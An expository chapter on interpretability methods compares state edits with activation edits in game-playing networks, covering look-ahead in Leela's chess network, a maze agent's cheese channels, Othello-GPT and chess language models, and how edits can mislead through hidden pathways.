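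From the edits that passed, the program chose the one that changed the weaker network's move probabilities least. It measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$JS(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

The weaker network's output is almost the same on the two resulting boards, but Leela's top move differs. Jenner and colleagues set the limits by looking at positions and report that they did not tune them on the patching results. Tuning on those results could have led them to choose limits that produce the expected answer.

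### What patching found in Leela's network

Leela's network has a list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares and updates every list in each of its 15 layers. It then computes a move's logit from only two lists, those for the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

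They patched one square in one layer at a time, using the version of the network that ignores the game history. In the early layers, the edited square had the largest effect, as expected, since the two inputs differ only there. In the middle layers, the third-move target had a notably large effect. In the late layers, the largest effect came from the first-move target, where the network reads off the logit. In the running example, where the edit is on h6, the square with the largest effect changes from h6 to h4 and then to g6.

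The next table gives the average effects in layer 10 and what a fall of each size would do to a move that starts at 50% or 90%.

| Patched square | Average fall in log odds | From 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-move target | 1.88 | 13% | 58% |
| Largest effect among the other squares | 0.55 | 37% | 84% |

To get the comparison figure of 0.55, Jenner and colleagues excluded the edited square and the two target squares, took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle, and averaged those values across puzzles. This makes the test harder to pass, because the largest of 61 numbers will often be high by chance. Sampling uncertainty is small, with two standard errors equal to 0.04 for the larger figure and 0.01 for the smaller.

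Patching the target square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Perhaps the reply was too obvious in these puzzles for the network to need much information about it. Or perhaps disrupting that information does no harm, because the player's first move is still good if the opponent plays something worse.

Information at the third-move target must reach the first-move target to influence the next move. Patching the attention heads one at a time singled out L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12). For each pair of squares, a head has an attention weight that sets how much information passes from one to the other. In L12H12, the weight from the third-move target to the first-move target was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 weights together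 had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. A "rook head", for example, connects squares that a rook could travel between. Jenner and colleagues blocked information flowing out of the third move's target square in the heads that matched the piece due to land there. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they used for this test, while blocking it in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

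These ablations do not use corrupted boards, so the choice of edits cannot explain their results. The results are also harder to attribute simply to h4 being an important square in the current position. In the running example, the rook has not reached h4 yet, but the network's choice of the knight move would depend on what a rook could do from there.

A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of squares, also identified the player's third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The patching and ablation results connect this information to the network's choice of move.

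### Edits selected by their effect

These experiments are not state-edit tests. In the running example, Leela's preferred move is a knight sacrifice, and after the edit on h6 it no longer is. That change was guaranteed, because the program searched through hundreds of edits for one that would make Leela abandon the sacrifice. It therefore doesn't confirm that Leela had detected the checkmate on h4.

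The requirements guarantee the size of the change as well. Leela gives the correct move at least 50% on the clean board and less than 10% on the corrupted one, so the total effect is always greater than

$$\ln\frac{0.5}{0.5}-\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}=2.2.$$

An agent that never looks ahead would probably pass too, because its preferred move must depend on some feature of the board, and at least one of several hundred edits is likely to change that feature. The number of puzzles with a suitable edit is therefore weak evidence about whether the agent looks ahead.

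The evidence comes from where patching has an effect. The requirements concern only the two networks' outputs on complete boards, not the third move or any particular square. An edit could meet them even if the information that changed Leela's output were spread across the board or stored next to the enemy king. Patching showed that this information was concentrated on the square where the player's piece would land on the third move, which Jenner and colleagues had reason to expect from the network's design.

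The same kind of edit could provide a behavioural test if researchers chose it without using Leela. They could use Stockfish to find edits that spoil the third move without changing the first move's immediate consequences, such as adding a pawn that blocks the rook's path to h4. Control edits would add a pawn that blocks an unimportant rook move. If Leela looks ahead, its log odds for the knight move should fall after the main edits and stay about the same after the controls. The results could then contradict the hypothesis, and researchers could still use every pair for patching, including those in which Leela does not react.

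### What the weaker network filters out

The weaker network affects the results twice, first through the choice of puzzles and then through the choice of edits. If an edit spoils a move for a simple reason, the weaker network usually reacts and the program discards the edit. The remaining edits mostly spoil the move for a reason further along the line of play, so they likely change something about the third move.

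The filter makes patching more sensitive to look-ahead if Leela has it, as intended. But the average effect of 1.88 doesn't measure how much of Leela's play depends on look-ahead, because any rule of thumb that both networks share is unlikely to appear in the results, however often Leela uses it. Jenner and colleagues claim only that look-ahead matters in some positions.

The filter also raised, from 47% to 83%, the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece and the opponent takes it. Most of the effects are much weaker in the other 17% of the filtered puzzles, where the single attention weight in L12H12 matters less than the other 4,095 together. The headline results therefore mostly reflect how Leela handles sacrifices.

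Another problem is that the weaker network may miss something for reasons unrelated to look-ahead. Leela's network has about 280 times as many parameters, so it can store many more patterns. A LessWrong essay, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, criticizes the look-ahead interpretation on similar grounds, arguing that pattern recognition could explain the findings. In reply, a commenter defends only the claim that the network has a particular internal structure, without saying how much of Leela's play is pattern recognition and how much is reasoning.

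The experiments support only that narrower claim. A pattern like "a knight sacrifice on g6 works if a rook can then reach h4" already includes the future move. A network that had learned thousands of such patterns might store information on h4 and pass it to g6, just as a network with a general method for looking ahead would. To tell the two kinds of network apart, a researcher would need positions whose patterns Leela is unlikely to have learned.

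The filter's contribution is easier to measure. A researcher could ignore the weaker network, choose edits at random from all those that lower Leela's probability for the old best move below 10%, and repeat the patching on the same puzzles. If the effect at the third move's target square fell from 1.88 to, say, 0.8, much of the original effect would be due to the choice of edits. Repeating the experiment on puzzles that the weaker network can solve would show how far the mechanism extends to easier positions.

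### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz asked whether Leela's network also uses the player's fifth and seventh moves. He used the same procedure for most of the corrupted boards and sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. For example, "112" means that the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move and the player's next move lands elsewhere, while "123" means that all three moves land on different squares.

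Sorting the puzzles revealed a difference that an average over all of them hides. Patching L12H12 had a clear effect in the 112 puzzles, lowering the log odds by 0.73, but a weaker one in every other group of three-move puzzles.

In five-move puzzles, patching the fifth-move target usually had some effect, and its size depended on the last three moves.

| Last three moves | Example | Effect of patching the last target |
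|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| All three moves have different targets | 11234 | Moderate |
| The opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there | 11233 | Weak |

The same order appeared for the third move, and partly for the seventh. Cruz suggests that the network uses similar mechanisms at each distance. The effects for the seventh move were small, and a probe for its target did only slightly better than on a random network, so this seems to be about as far as the network can look ahead. He required at least 50 puzzles in each group he analysed, but he derived the rule from the same groups it describes. The rule would be more convincing if it predicted the results for puzzles he had not examined.

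The network represents the opponent's moves without any clear sign that it uses them. Probes identified the target squares of the opponent's replies with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect in any group where they differed from the player's targets.

Cruz also looked for signs that the network considers more than one line of play. He needed positions where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and both moves had predictable continuations. The player's moves in the two lines had to land on four different squares, and neither line could end in a quick checkmate. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 met these conditions.

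These puzzles needed a different kind of corrupted board, because an edit that spoils only one line would by itself make Leela favour the other. Cruz applied the requirements to both lines, so each first move stayed legal but became much less attractive. Patching a single square could then show which line the information there supported.

Patching the third-move target of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network holds information about both lines at once, but it is weaker evidence that the network compares them. When two moves share nearly all the probability, the log odds of one are close to the difference between their logits, so anything that lowers one logit makes the other move more likely. The groups were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in those shown, and in at least half of the puzzles Leela noticeably preferred one of the two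 moves.

Cruz also built positions by hand in which two different sacrifices each lead to checkmate, because he found none among the Lichess puzzles. Leela sometimes chose neither sacrifice, even in fairly simple positions. In one position, he changed the board to discourage some tempting rook moves. Leela then preferred the checkmates, and L12H12 attended to the squares involved much more strongly. A general method for looking ahead should have found these checkmates without the change, so the failures fit the idea that Leela relies on patterns it has encountered before. But a handful of constructed positions is weak evidence, and Cruz acknowledges that his results cannot establish whether the network plans or recognises sophisticated patterns.

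### Solutions that the network finds but doesn't play

Leela's network sometimes favours the correct move in the middle layers but then plays a different move. Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to find these cases, which they call forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them with the usual difficulty filters.

They repeated the patching experiments on the forgotten puzzles but had to change how they chose the edits. The correct move already has a low probability in these puzzles, often below 10%, so the original requirement would not ensure that an edit had any effect. Instead, they required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1.0. If the move starts at 5.8%, it has to fall to about 2.2% or lower. They were also stricter about the value of the position, which had to get worse by more than 0.1.

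They then left out puzzles in which the categories of squares overlapped, for example because the edit was on one of the target squares. This left 5,597 forgotten puzzles and 12,080 solved ones. They describe this exclusion as part of the original method, so the patching averages in both studies probably cover far fewer puzzles than the full sets.

Patching gave the same pattern in forgotten puzzles as in solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects. The third-move target mattered in the middle and late layers, and its influence faded after layer 11 as the first-move target's influence grew. Removing the single attention weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

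These results show that look-ahead is active in forgotten puzzles, but the correct move might still have ranked first in the middle layers for another reason. After layer 10, the network's provisional moves are weak, with a rating of about 1,080 compared with about 2,270 for its final moves. The earlier layers tend to rank captures and checks highly, and these are often the correct moves in puzzles.

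Sandmann and colleagues tested this by measuring how often the middle-layer solution depends on look-ahead. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer and patching had shown signs of look-ahead. Removing the one attention weight in L12H12 displaced the correct move in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they removed the other 4,095 weights. Also removing a similar weight in head L13H3 raised the figure to 44.4%.

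The increase from 29.9% to 44.4% is an example of the backup problem, since removing one weight at a time understates their combined effect. Information could also take other routes, so Sandmann and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds. The rates support the claim that look-ahead produced the solution in many of these puzzles, but they don't show how many of the others the middle layers solved by favouring forcing moves.

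The network usually drops the correct move late. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention layer, so the change happens in the final step, which processes each square separately. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues think training has biased the late layers toward safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

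The training target does not explain the failures. Leela's network learns to predict which moves a search will spend most time on. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move.

To test the safety explanation, they shifted the activations in layer 13 in a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. They worked out this direction from ordinary games rather than puzzles. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously got wrong and failed 129 it had previously got right.

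However, the same change also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that the network had not solved at any layer, where there was no solution in the middle layers to recover. It probably worked on these by making the network play more boldly, which helps in puzzles because the answer is so often a sacrifice. The change recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the same set, so having found the move in an earlier layer does seem to help. But the difference between 62.4% and 34.4% is better evidence for a suppressed solution than the 71.7% alone.

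In a forgotten puzzle, Leela may play the same quiet move even after an edit removes the checkmate at the end of the line. The edit's effect would then show only in the log odds of the sacrifice.

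## State edits and activation edits compared

Mini and colleagues ran both kinds of edit on the same maze network, the one that goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the top right corner in others. They moved the cheese in the game and also edited the eleven channels whose high values follow the cheese. Comparing the effects of the two edits shows how much of the cheese's influence passes through those channels.

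### Swapping the cheese channels

In one experiment, the researchers replaced the activations in the eleven channels with those from a second maze. If later layers use these channels to locate the cheese, the agent should act as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze. When the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, the swap should not change the agent's behavior, so it serves as a control edit.

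The swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in different places, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The standard errors are about 3.5 and 2.2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some information about other things, such as the walls.

Mini and colleagues don't report how often moving the cheese itself between the same two places changes the action, so it is hard to say whether 40% is a lot. The eleven channels would account for most of the state edit's effect if that edit changed the action in 45% of mazes, but for less than half if it changed the action in 90%.

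The researchers also swapped eleven channels chosen at random from the others. This time they averaged the change in action probabilities over all the free squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, a different cheese location adds 0.38 points to the effect of the cheese-tracking channels and nothing to the effect of the random ones. But about 70% of the cheese-tracking channels' effect remains when the cheese is in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are somewhat weaker than they would be if the channels depended only on the cheese's location.

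### Writing a cheese location into the network

The researchers also manually set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to a chosen part of the maze. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, although the other 32,767 activations at that stage of the network were unchanged.

To measure how well this works, they calculated a *normalized path probability* for each square. Suppose the shortest path from the start to the square takes $t$ steps, and the agent takes the correct action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ with probability $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$. The measure is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

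$$P=\Bigl(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Bigr)^{1/t}.$$

If every step has probability 0.9, then $P$ is 0.9 however long the path is, so distance alone doesn't lower a square's score. A single low-probability step still reduces $P$, which falls to 0.68 when the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3.

The researchers removed the cheese from 100 mazes and targeted every square in turn. In the 13 by 13 mazes, the agent's average probability of taking a correct step toward the target was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Over a ten-step path, that difference roughly doubles the chance of making no errors, from 1.3% to 2.6%. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit.

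Mini and colleagues conclude that circuits outside the eleven channels also track the cheese. That is likely, but the shortfall could also come from the edit itself. Real cheese probably affects several neighbouring activations, with different strengths in different channels, whereas the researchers set one activation per channel to a fixed value. The activation grid is also coarser than the maze, with 256 points for 625 squares, so one activation covers about two and a half squares and can't pick out one exactly.

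A researcher could separate these explanations by copying activations instead of writing them in. At each step, they would run the network with real cheese on the target square and copy the eleven channels into the run without cheese. If the agent still reaches the target less reliably than with real cheese, the missing influence must lie in the other 117 channels. Copying all 128 channels would patch the whole layer and so exactly reproduce the effect of moving the cheese.

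### The cheese vector

The same team also tried to make the agent ignore the cheese. They ran the network on a maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at its starting square, and took the difference between the activations. They call this difference the cheese vector. Let $A(c,x)$ be the activations with cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $x$, let $\varnothing$ mean that there is no cheese, and let $x_0$ be the starting square. Subtracting the vector gives

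$$A(c,x)-\bigl[A(c,x_0)-A(\varnothing,x_0)\bigr].$$

In 100 mazes, the subtraction greatly reduced the agent's probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square. In several mazes that the researchers examined closely, the agent behaved as it did when they removed the cheese from the game, though in at least one maze it did not.

The formula guarantees this match at the starting square, because when $x=x_0$ everything cancels except $A(\varnothing,x_0)$, which is what the network computes in a maze without cheese. The match is evidence only at other squares, where it shows that the cheese's contribution to the activations depends little on the mouse's position. The vector also worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of the original location, so it seems to depend mainly on the cheese rather than the walls.

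Adding the vector did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese. At the starting square, the addition produces $2A(c,x_0)-A(\varnothing,x_0)$, which counts the cheese's contribution twice. A piece of cheese is either in the maze or not, so there is no game state to compare this with. The agent may respond to whether cheese is present rather than to how strongly the channels activate for it.

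The cheese vector also relies on a maze without cheese, which the network never saw in training because every maze contained cheese and the episode ended when the mouse reached it. The difference between the two runs therefore includes the network's reaction to a missing goal as well as the cheese's location. Comparing runs with the cheese in two different places would avoid this, and the agent could complete the task in both.

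For a second vector, the researchers edited the walls so that the agent could get further into the top right corner, and took the difference in activations between the edited maze and the original. Unlike with the first vector, adding this one made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. An activation edit that has an effect therefore won't necessarily have the opposite effect when reversed.

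### A direction for pinned pieces

Pins in chess are a harder test because they nearly always come with other features. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 case study from the machine learning conference ICML, looked for representations of absolute pins (pins against the king) in a chess network with 270 million parameters. The network plays without searching and estimates a move's value by sorting it into one of many buckets, each covering a range of winning chances.

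A linear probe detected pins well, and better than probes trained on the raw board, on the activations of an untrained network or on random labels. When the researchers then shifted the activations along the probe's direction, the network's value estimates changed. Taken alone, these two results suggest that the network represents pins and uses that representation.

The control results weaken that conclusion. The researchers shifted the activations by the same amount along a direction for a broader feature, the alignment of a king with an enemy rook, bishop or queen, whether or not a piece is pinned between them. This shift had a larger effect than the one along the pin direction, although the two directions were almost at right angles. The network's value estimates may depend more on alignment than on pins, or they may be sensitive to many directions, including the pin direction.

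In the other control, on individual moves, the shift often pushed the value estimate into a different bucket but rarely changed the move the network recommended. This can happen if the shift affects all moves alike, for example by lowering each move's winning chance by four points.

A state edit could test the same claim by unpinning the piece while keeping the rook and king in line. Suppose White has a knight on e4, protected by a pawn on f3, and Black has a rook on e8 and a pawn on d7. No other pieces stand between the rook and the bottom of the board, the rest of the position is roughly even, and it is Black's turn. Advancing the pawn to d5 attacks the knight, which is a strong move if the knight can't move away.

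| White's other pawn | White's king | Rook and king in line | Knight pinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| d2 | e1 | Yes | Yes |
| e2 | e1 | Yes | No |
| e2 | f1 | No | No |

If the network uses the pin, the value of the pawn advance relative to Black's other moves should fall when White's pawn is moved from d2 to e2. If the network responds only to alignment, that relative value should stay about the same with the pawn on e2 but change when the king moves to f1. Comparing moves cancels any shift common to all of them.

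The test has Black to move because Black's legal moves are the same on all three boards. Unpinning the knight gives White new legal moves, so if White were to move, White's options would change whether or not the network understood pins. The pawn on e2 also has other effects, such as changing which squares White's pieces can reach, so the researcher should repeat the test with blocking pieces on different squares and with pins along diagonals. A chess program can check that the pawn advance is better when the knight is pinned.

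### Changing the board inside an Othello network

Some networks never receive a board that a researcher could edit. Othello-GPT, a small network of the type used in language models, receives only the list of moves played so far. Li and colleagues (2023) trained it to predict legal moves and found that they could read the board from its activations. They then edited this internal board, sometimes into positions that no legal game reaches.

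In Othello, for example, Black can open on d3, which turns over the white disc on d4. Black then has discs on d3, d4, d5 and e4, White has one on e5, and White can play c3, c5 or e3. If a researcher then edits the model's activations to represent the disc on d4 as white, they represent a board that no game leads to, but the rules still determine which moves are legal on it.

| | White's legal moves |
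|---|---|
| Original board | c3, c5, e3 |
| Board with d4 turned white | c5, d2, d6, e3, f4 |

If the network's later layers compute the moves from its internal board, the network should stop predicting c3 and start predicting d2, d6 and f4. Editing the input can't set up this test, because no sequence of legal moves leads to the edited board.

Unreachable boards are also useful because the network can't have memorised which moves usually follow them. The more specific the predicted change, the harder it is to attribute to disturbance. An edit that merely confused the network might remove c3 from its predictions, but it would be unlikely to add exactly the three moves that have become legal.

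Li and colleagues used nonlinear probes for their edits. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023) presents a simpler method. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe can read the board when the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", and adding the corresponding directions to the activations changes the predicted moves. In the small case above, White is to move, so the edit changes d4 from "yours" to "mine". *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) reports almost perfect success with simple edits of this kind.

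*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe read the board almost perfectly from a network trained on random legal moves, and that a similar probe worked even on a one-layer network. Only the activation edits show that the predicted moves depend on the internal board.

### Chess language models

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) ran a larger version of the same experiment in chess. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, they trained a 12-layer network on 94 million Lichess games, written as lists of moves. The network's first choice was legal 99.9% of the time. They then used probe directions to remove the piece the network was most likely to move, and measured how much probability the network gave to moves that were legal without that piece.

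Across nearly half a million edits of all kinds, this share averaged 88.8% after a probe-based edit. Without any edit, it was 41.0%, because the network puts about 60% of its probability on its top move, which is impossible once the piece has gone. Random changes of the same size left the top move unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the direction of the edit mattered.

However, the measure can't show that the network now chooses moves as if the piece were gone. The score would be close to 100% even if the edit only stopped the network from choosing the piece's square and the lost probability was spread over the other moves. A stricter test would measure the probability of moves that become legal when the piece disappears, such as a rook move through its square. Some edits also removed a king, which made the position illegal.

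Davis and colleagues give an example in which the edit moves pieces instead of only removing them. After White opens with pawn to e4 and Black replies with pawn to d5, the network gives 75.8% of its probability to capturing the black pawn. They edited the activations to place Black's pawns on d7 and e5 instead of d5 and e7, which leaves White's e4 pawn with no legal move. The network then gave that pawn almost no probability and gave 76% to moving the d2 pawn.

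Unlike an unreachable board, this position can be produced with an ordinary input in which Black plays the pawn to e5 instead of d5. Most players bring out the knight from g1 there, so 76% for the d2 pawn is surprisingly high. The edit may have changed where the network places Black's pawns without producing everything else that the real position would. Running the network on the real moves would show whether it did.

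Probes read the board most accurately in layers 7 and 8, but edits worked best between layers 3 and 7 and became less effective after that. Davis and colleagues suggest that edits to later layers fail because the network has already used the information. In the pin study, the best layers for probing also differed from the best layers for patching. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found that probes for concepts such as control of the centre reached 85% accuracy in the early layers of a 270-million-parameter network, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. A researcher who edits only the layer where a probe works best could therefore miss an effect.

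Knowing how the network computes its board representation would help in choosing which layer to edit. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm for how a similar network does this.

Activation edits can also target properties that aren't part of the game state. Karvonen's *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* studied a chess language model whose activations contain an estimate of the players' skill. Shifting the activations towards higher skill improved the model's win rate. A state edit can't do this directly, because the board position doesn't record how skilled the players are. Replacing earlier moves with better ones would raise the apparent skill, but would usually change the position too.

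### Activations that no input produces

Editing a state can create a board unlike any in training, and editing activations can produce a combination that no input would cause. This can happen even when each edited value is copied from a real state. Suppose a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius 1 around zero, and one state gives $(1,0)$ while another gives $(0,1)$. Combining the first number from the first state with the second number from the second state produces $(1,1)$, which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

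In the maze, swapping the eleven channels may have a similar result. Those channels now encode the cheese as on the left, but if other channels also track it, they still encode it as on the right, a contradiction the agent never faced in training.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested three common kinds of activation edit on language models and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but misleading if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive for natural inputs but affects the output after the edit.

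In one constructed example, a network receives two kinds of input, A and B. It adds up three units and answers "A" if the total is above zero. The researcher adds the average difference between the activations for A and B to the activations for B.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
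| B, first case, after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network answers "A" for both edited inputs, so the edit succeeds completely if judged only by the answers. For one of the inputs, though, the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is zero for every natural input, so that result doesn't show how the network normally recognises A.

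An edit can also leave the output unchanged in one context and alter it in another, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing edits in different contexts. To keep edited activations closer to natural ones, they add a penalty for straying from the average activations of natural inputs that have the intended features. In a toy network, the penalty reduced a measure of the distance between the edited and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without making the edits less accurate. They warn that a smaller distance reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

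One software tool turns distance into a warning. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the networks that score language models' answers, measures how far a patched activation $a$ lies from the natural ones, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$D=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}.$$

By default, the tool flags activations with $D$ above 2 and treats them as potentially misleading if the patch has at least a tenth of the original effect. A threshold of 2 is reasonable for a single number but too low for a long list of them. If a component has 768 normally distributed activations, a typical natural input has $D\approx\sqrt{768}\approx28$, so the tool would flag nearly everything unless it rescales the distance.

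Distance also has a deeper problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on any of the test inputs. After each activation edit, the researchers could switch the pathways off. If the expected answer then disappeared, the edit had worked through the wrong mechanism.

They tested whether distance from natural activations could identify these false successes. A useful measure would rate a false success as farther away than a genuine one most of the time, and guessing would do so half the time. On a task about gender pronouns, two common distance measures did so only 21% to 46% of the time, so the false successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. This is probably because a small change was enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal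 mechanism often took a larger one.

Liu and Chen had more success when they examined later layers. They reran each edited input while keeping later units within the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. When the pathway pushed individual units out of range, this test ranked false successes above genuine ones 82% to 100% of the time. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural. Also restricting the combinations helped in some models and tasks.

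The danger was greatest when an algorithm searched for the edit that best produced the expected answer. When the researchers planted pathways that pushed units out of range, 81% to 100% of the successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. In GPT-2, an early language model, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't solve the problem when the researchers barred the search from the directions the model normally uses.

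In models without planted pathways, copying all the activations at one position never produced a success that depended on out-of-range units. For the other standard edits, at most 0.8% of successes depended on such units. But the same check detected at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that kept each unit in range, so it can't rule out false successes of that kind.

These measurements come from language models and toy networks, so they don't show how common the problem is in game-playing agents. In a game, though, a researcher can often compare the edited run with a natural one. After setting the activation in channel 55, for example, the researcher could place real cheese at the same spot and compare the later layers in the two runs. If the edit activates units that real cheese doesn't, the edit's effect on the agent's route may come from a hidden pathway.

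### Choosing between the methods

The two methods differ in what they disturb and what they require.

| | State edit | Activation edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Naturalness** | All the activations come from one input, though the state may be unfamiliar | The combination of activations may be one that no input produces |
| **Precision** | Affects everything in the network that depends on the edited object | Can change one component, but that component may carry several features |
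| **Access needed** | The game program and the agent's actions | The inside of the network |
| **What it can establish** | Whether behaviour depends on what the researcher changed in the game | Whether behaviour can depend on the edited activations, and where in the network |

If an agent's network is private, researchers can edit the game state but not the activations, though small effects are hard to detect from moves alone.

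A state edit tests more directly what the agent responds to in ordinary play, because every layer runs normally. An activation edit can show that certain activation values control behaviour even if the network never produces them on its own.

### When the two edits agree or disagree

Using both methods on the same states produces one of four outcomes, each with more than one possible reading.

| | Activation edit changes behaviour | Activation edit does not change behaviour |
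|---|---|---|
| **State edit changes behaviour** | The agent responds to the feature, and the edited activations help to transmit it; or both edits share a side effect; or the activation edit works through a hidden pathway | The feature has its effect through other components, or through a second copy; or the activation edit is too weak, too late or in the wrong direction; or the state edit works through a side effect |
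| **State edit does not change behaviour** | The activations can control behaviour, but the feature doesn't normally do so through them; or a second cue in the state makes up for the edited one; or the activation edit has unnatural effects | The agent doesn't use the feature in these states; or both edits miss a second cue or copy; or the measure is too coarse |

The maze experiments belong in the top left cell, since the agent often follows both real cheese and an edited cheese location. The pin study can't go in any cell until someone makes the corresponding state edit. If unpinning the knight had no effect while the shift along the pin direction still changed the value estimates, the shift would provide little evidence about how the network handles pins in ordinary positions. Even if both changed the value estimates, the recommended move might rarely change, so the study could belong in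 one cell for values and another for moves.

If the state edit changes behaviour but the activation edit does not, the researcher can check that the patching works by copying a whole layer's activations from the run on the edited state into the run on the original state. Copying half of the layer, then a quarter, can narrow down which part carries the feature's influence, although a second copy of the feature in the other half may hide the effect. Editing earlier layers would also show whether the original activation edit was made too late in the network.

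If only the activation edit changes behaviour, the researcher should first remove any second cue from the state and repeat the state edit. If the state edit still has no effect, the researcher can compare the edited activations with those from real states to check whether the network ever produces anything like them.

Agreement between a state edit and an activation edit is weaker evidence than it seems when both use the same pair of states. If a researcher deletes a queen to remove a fork, then patches in activations from the board without the queen, the loss of material rather than the loss of the fork could lower the log odds of the knight's move in both tests. Taking the activations from a board where the queen has moved to a safe square would avoid this shared confound.
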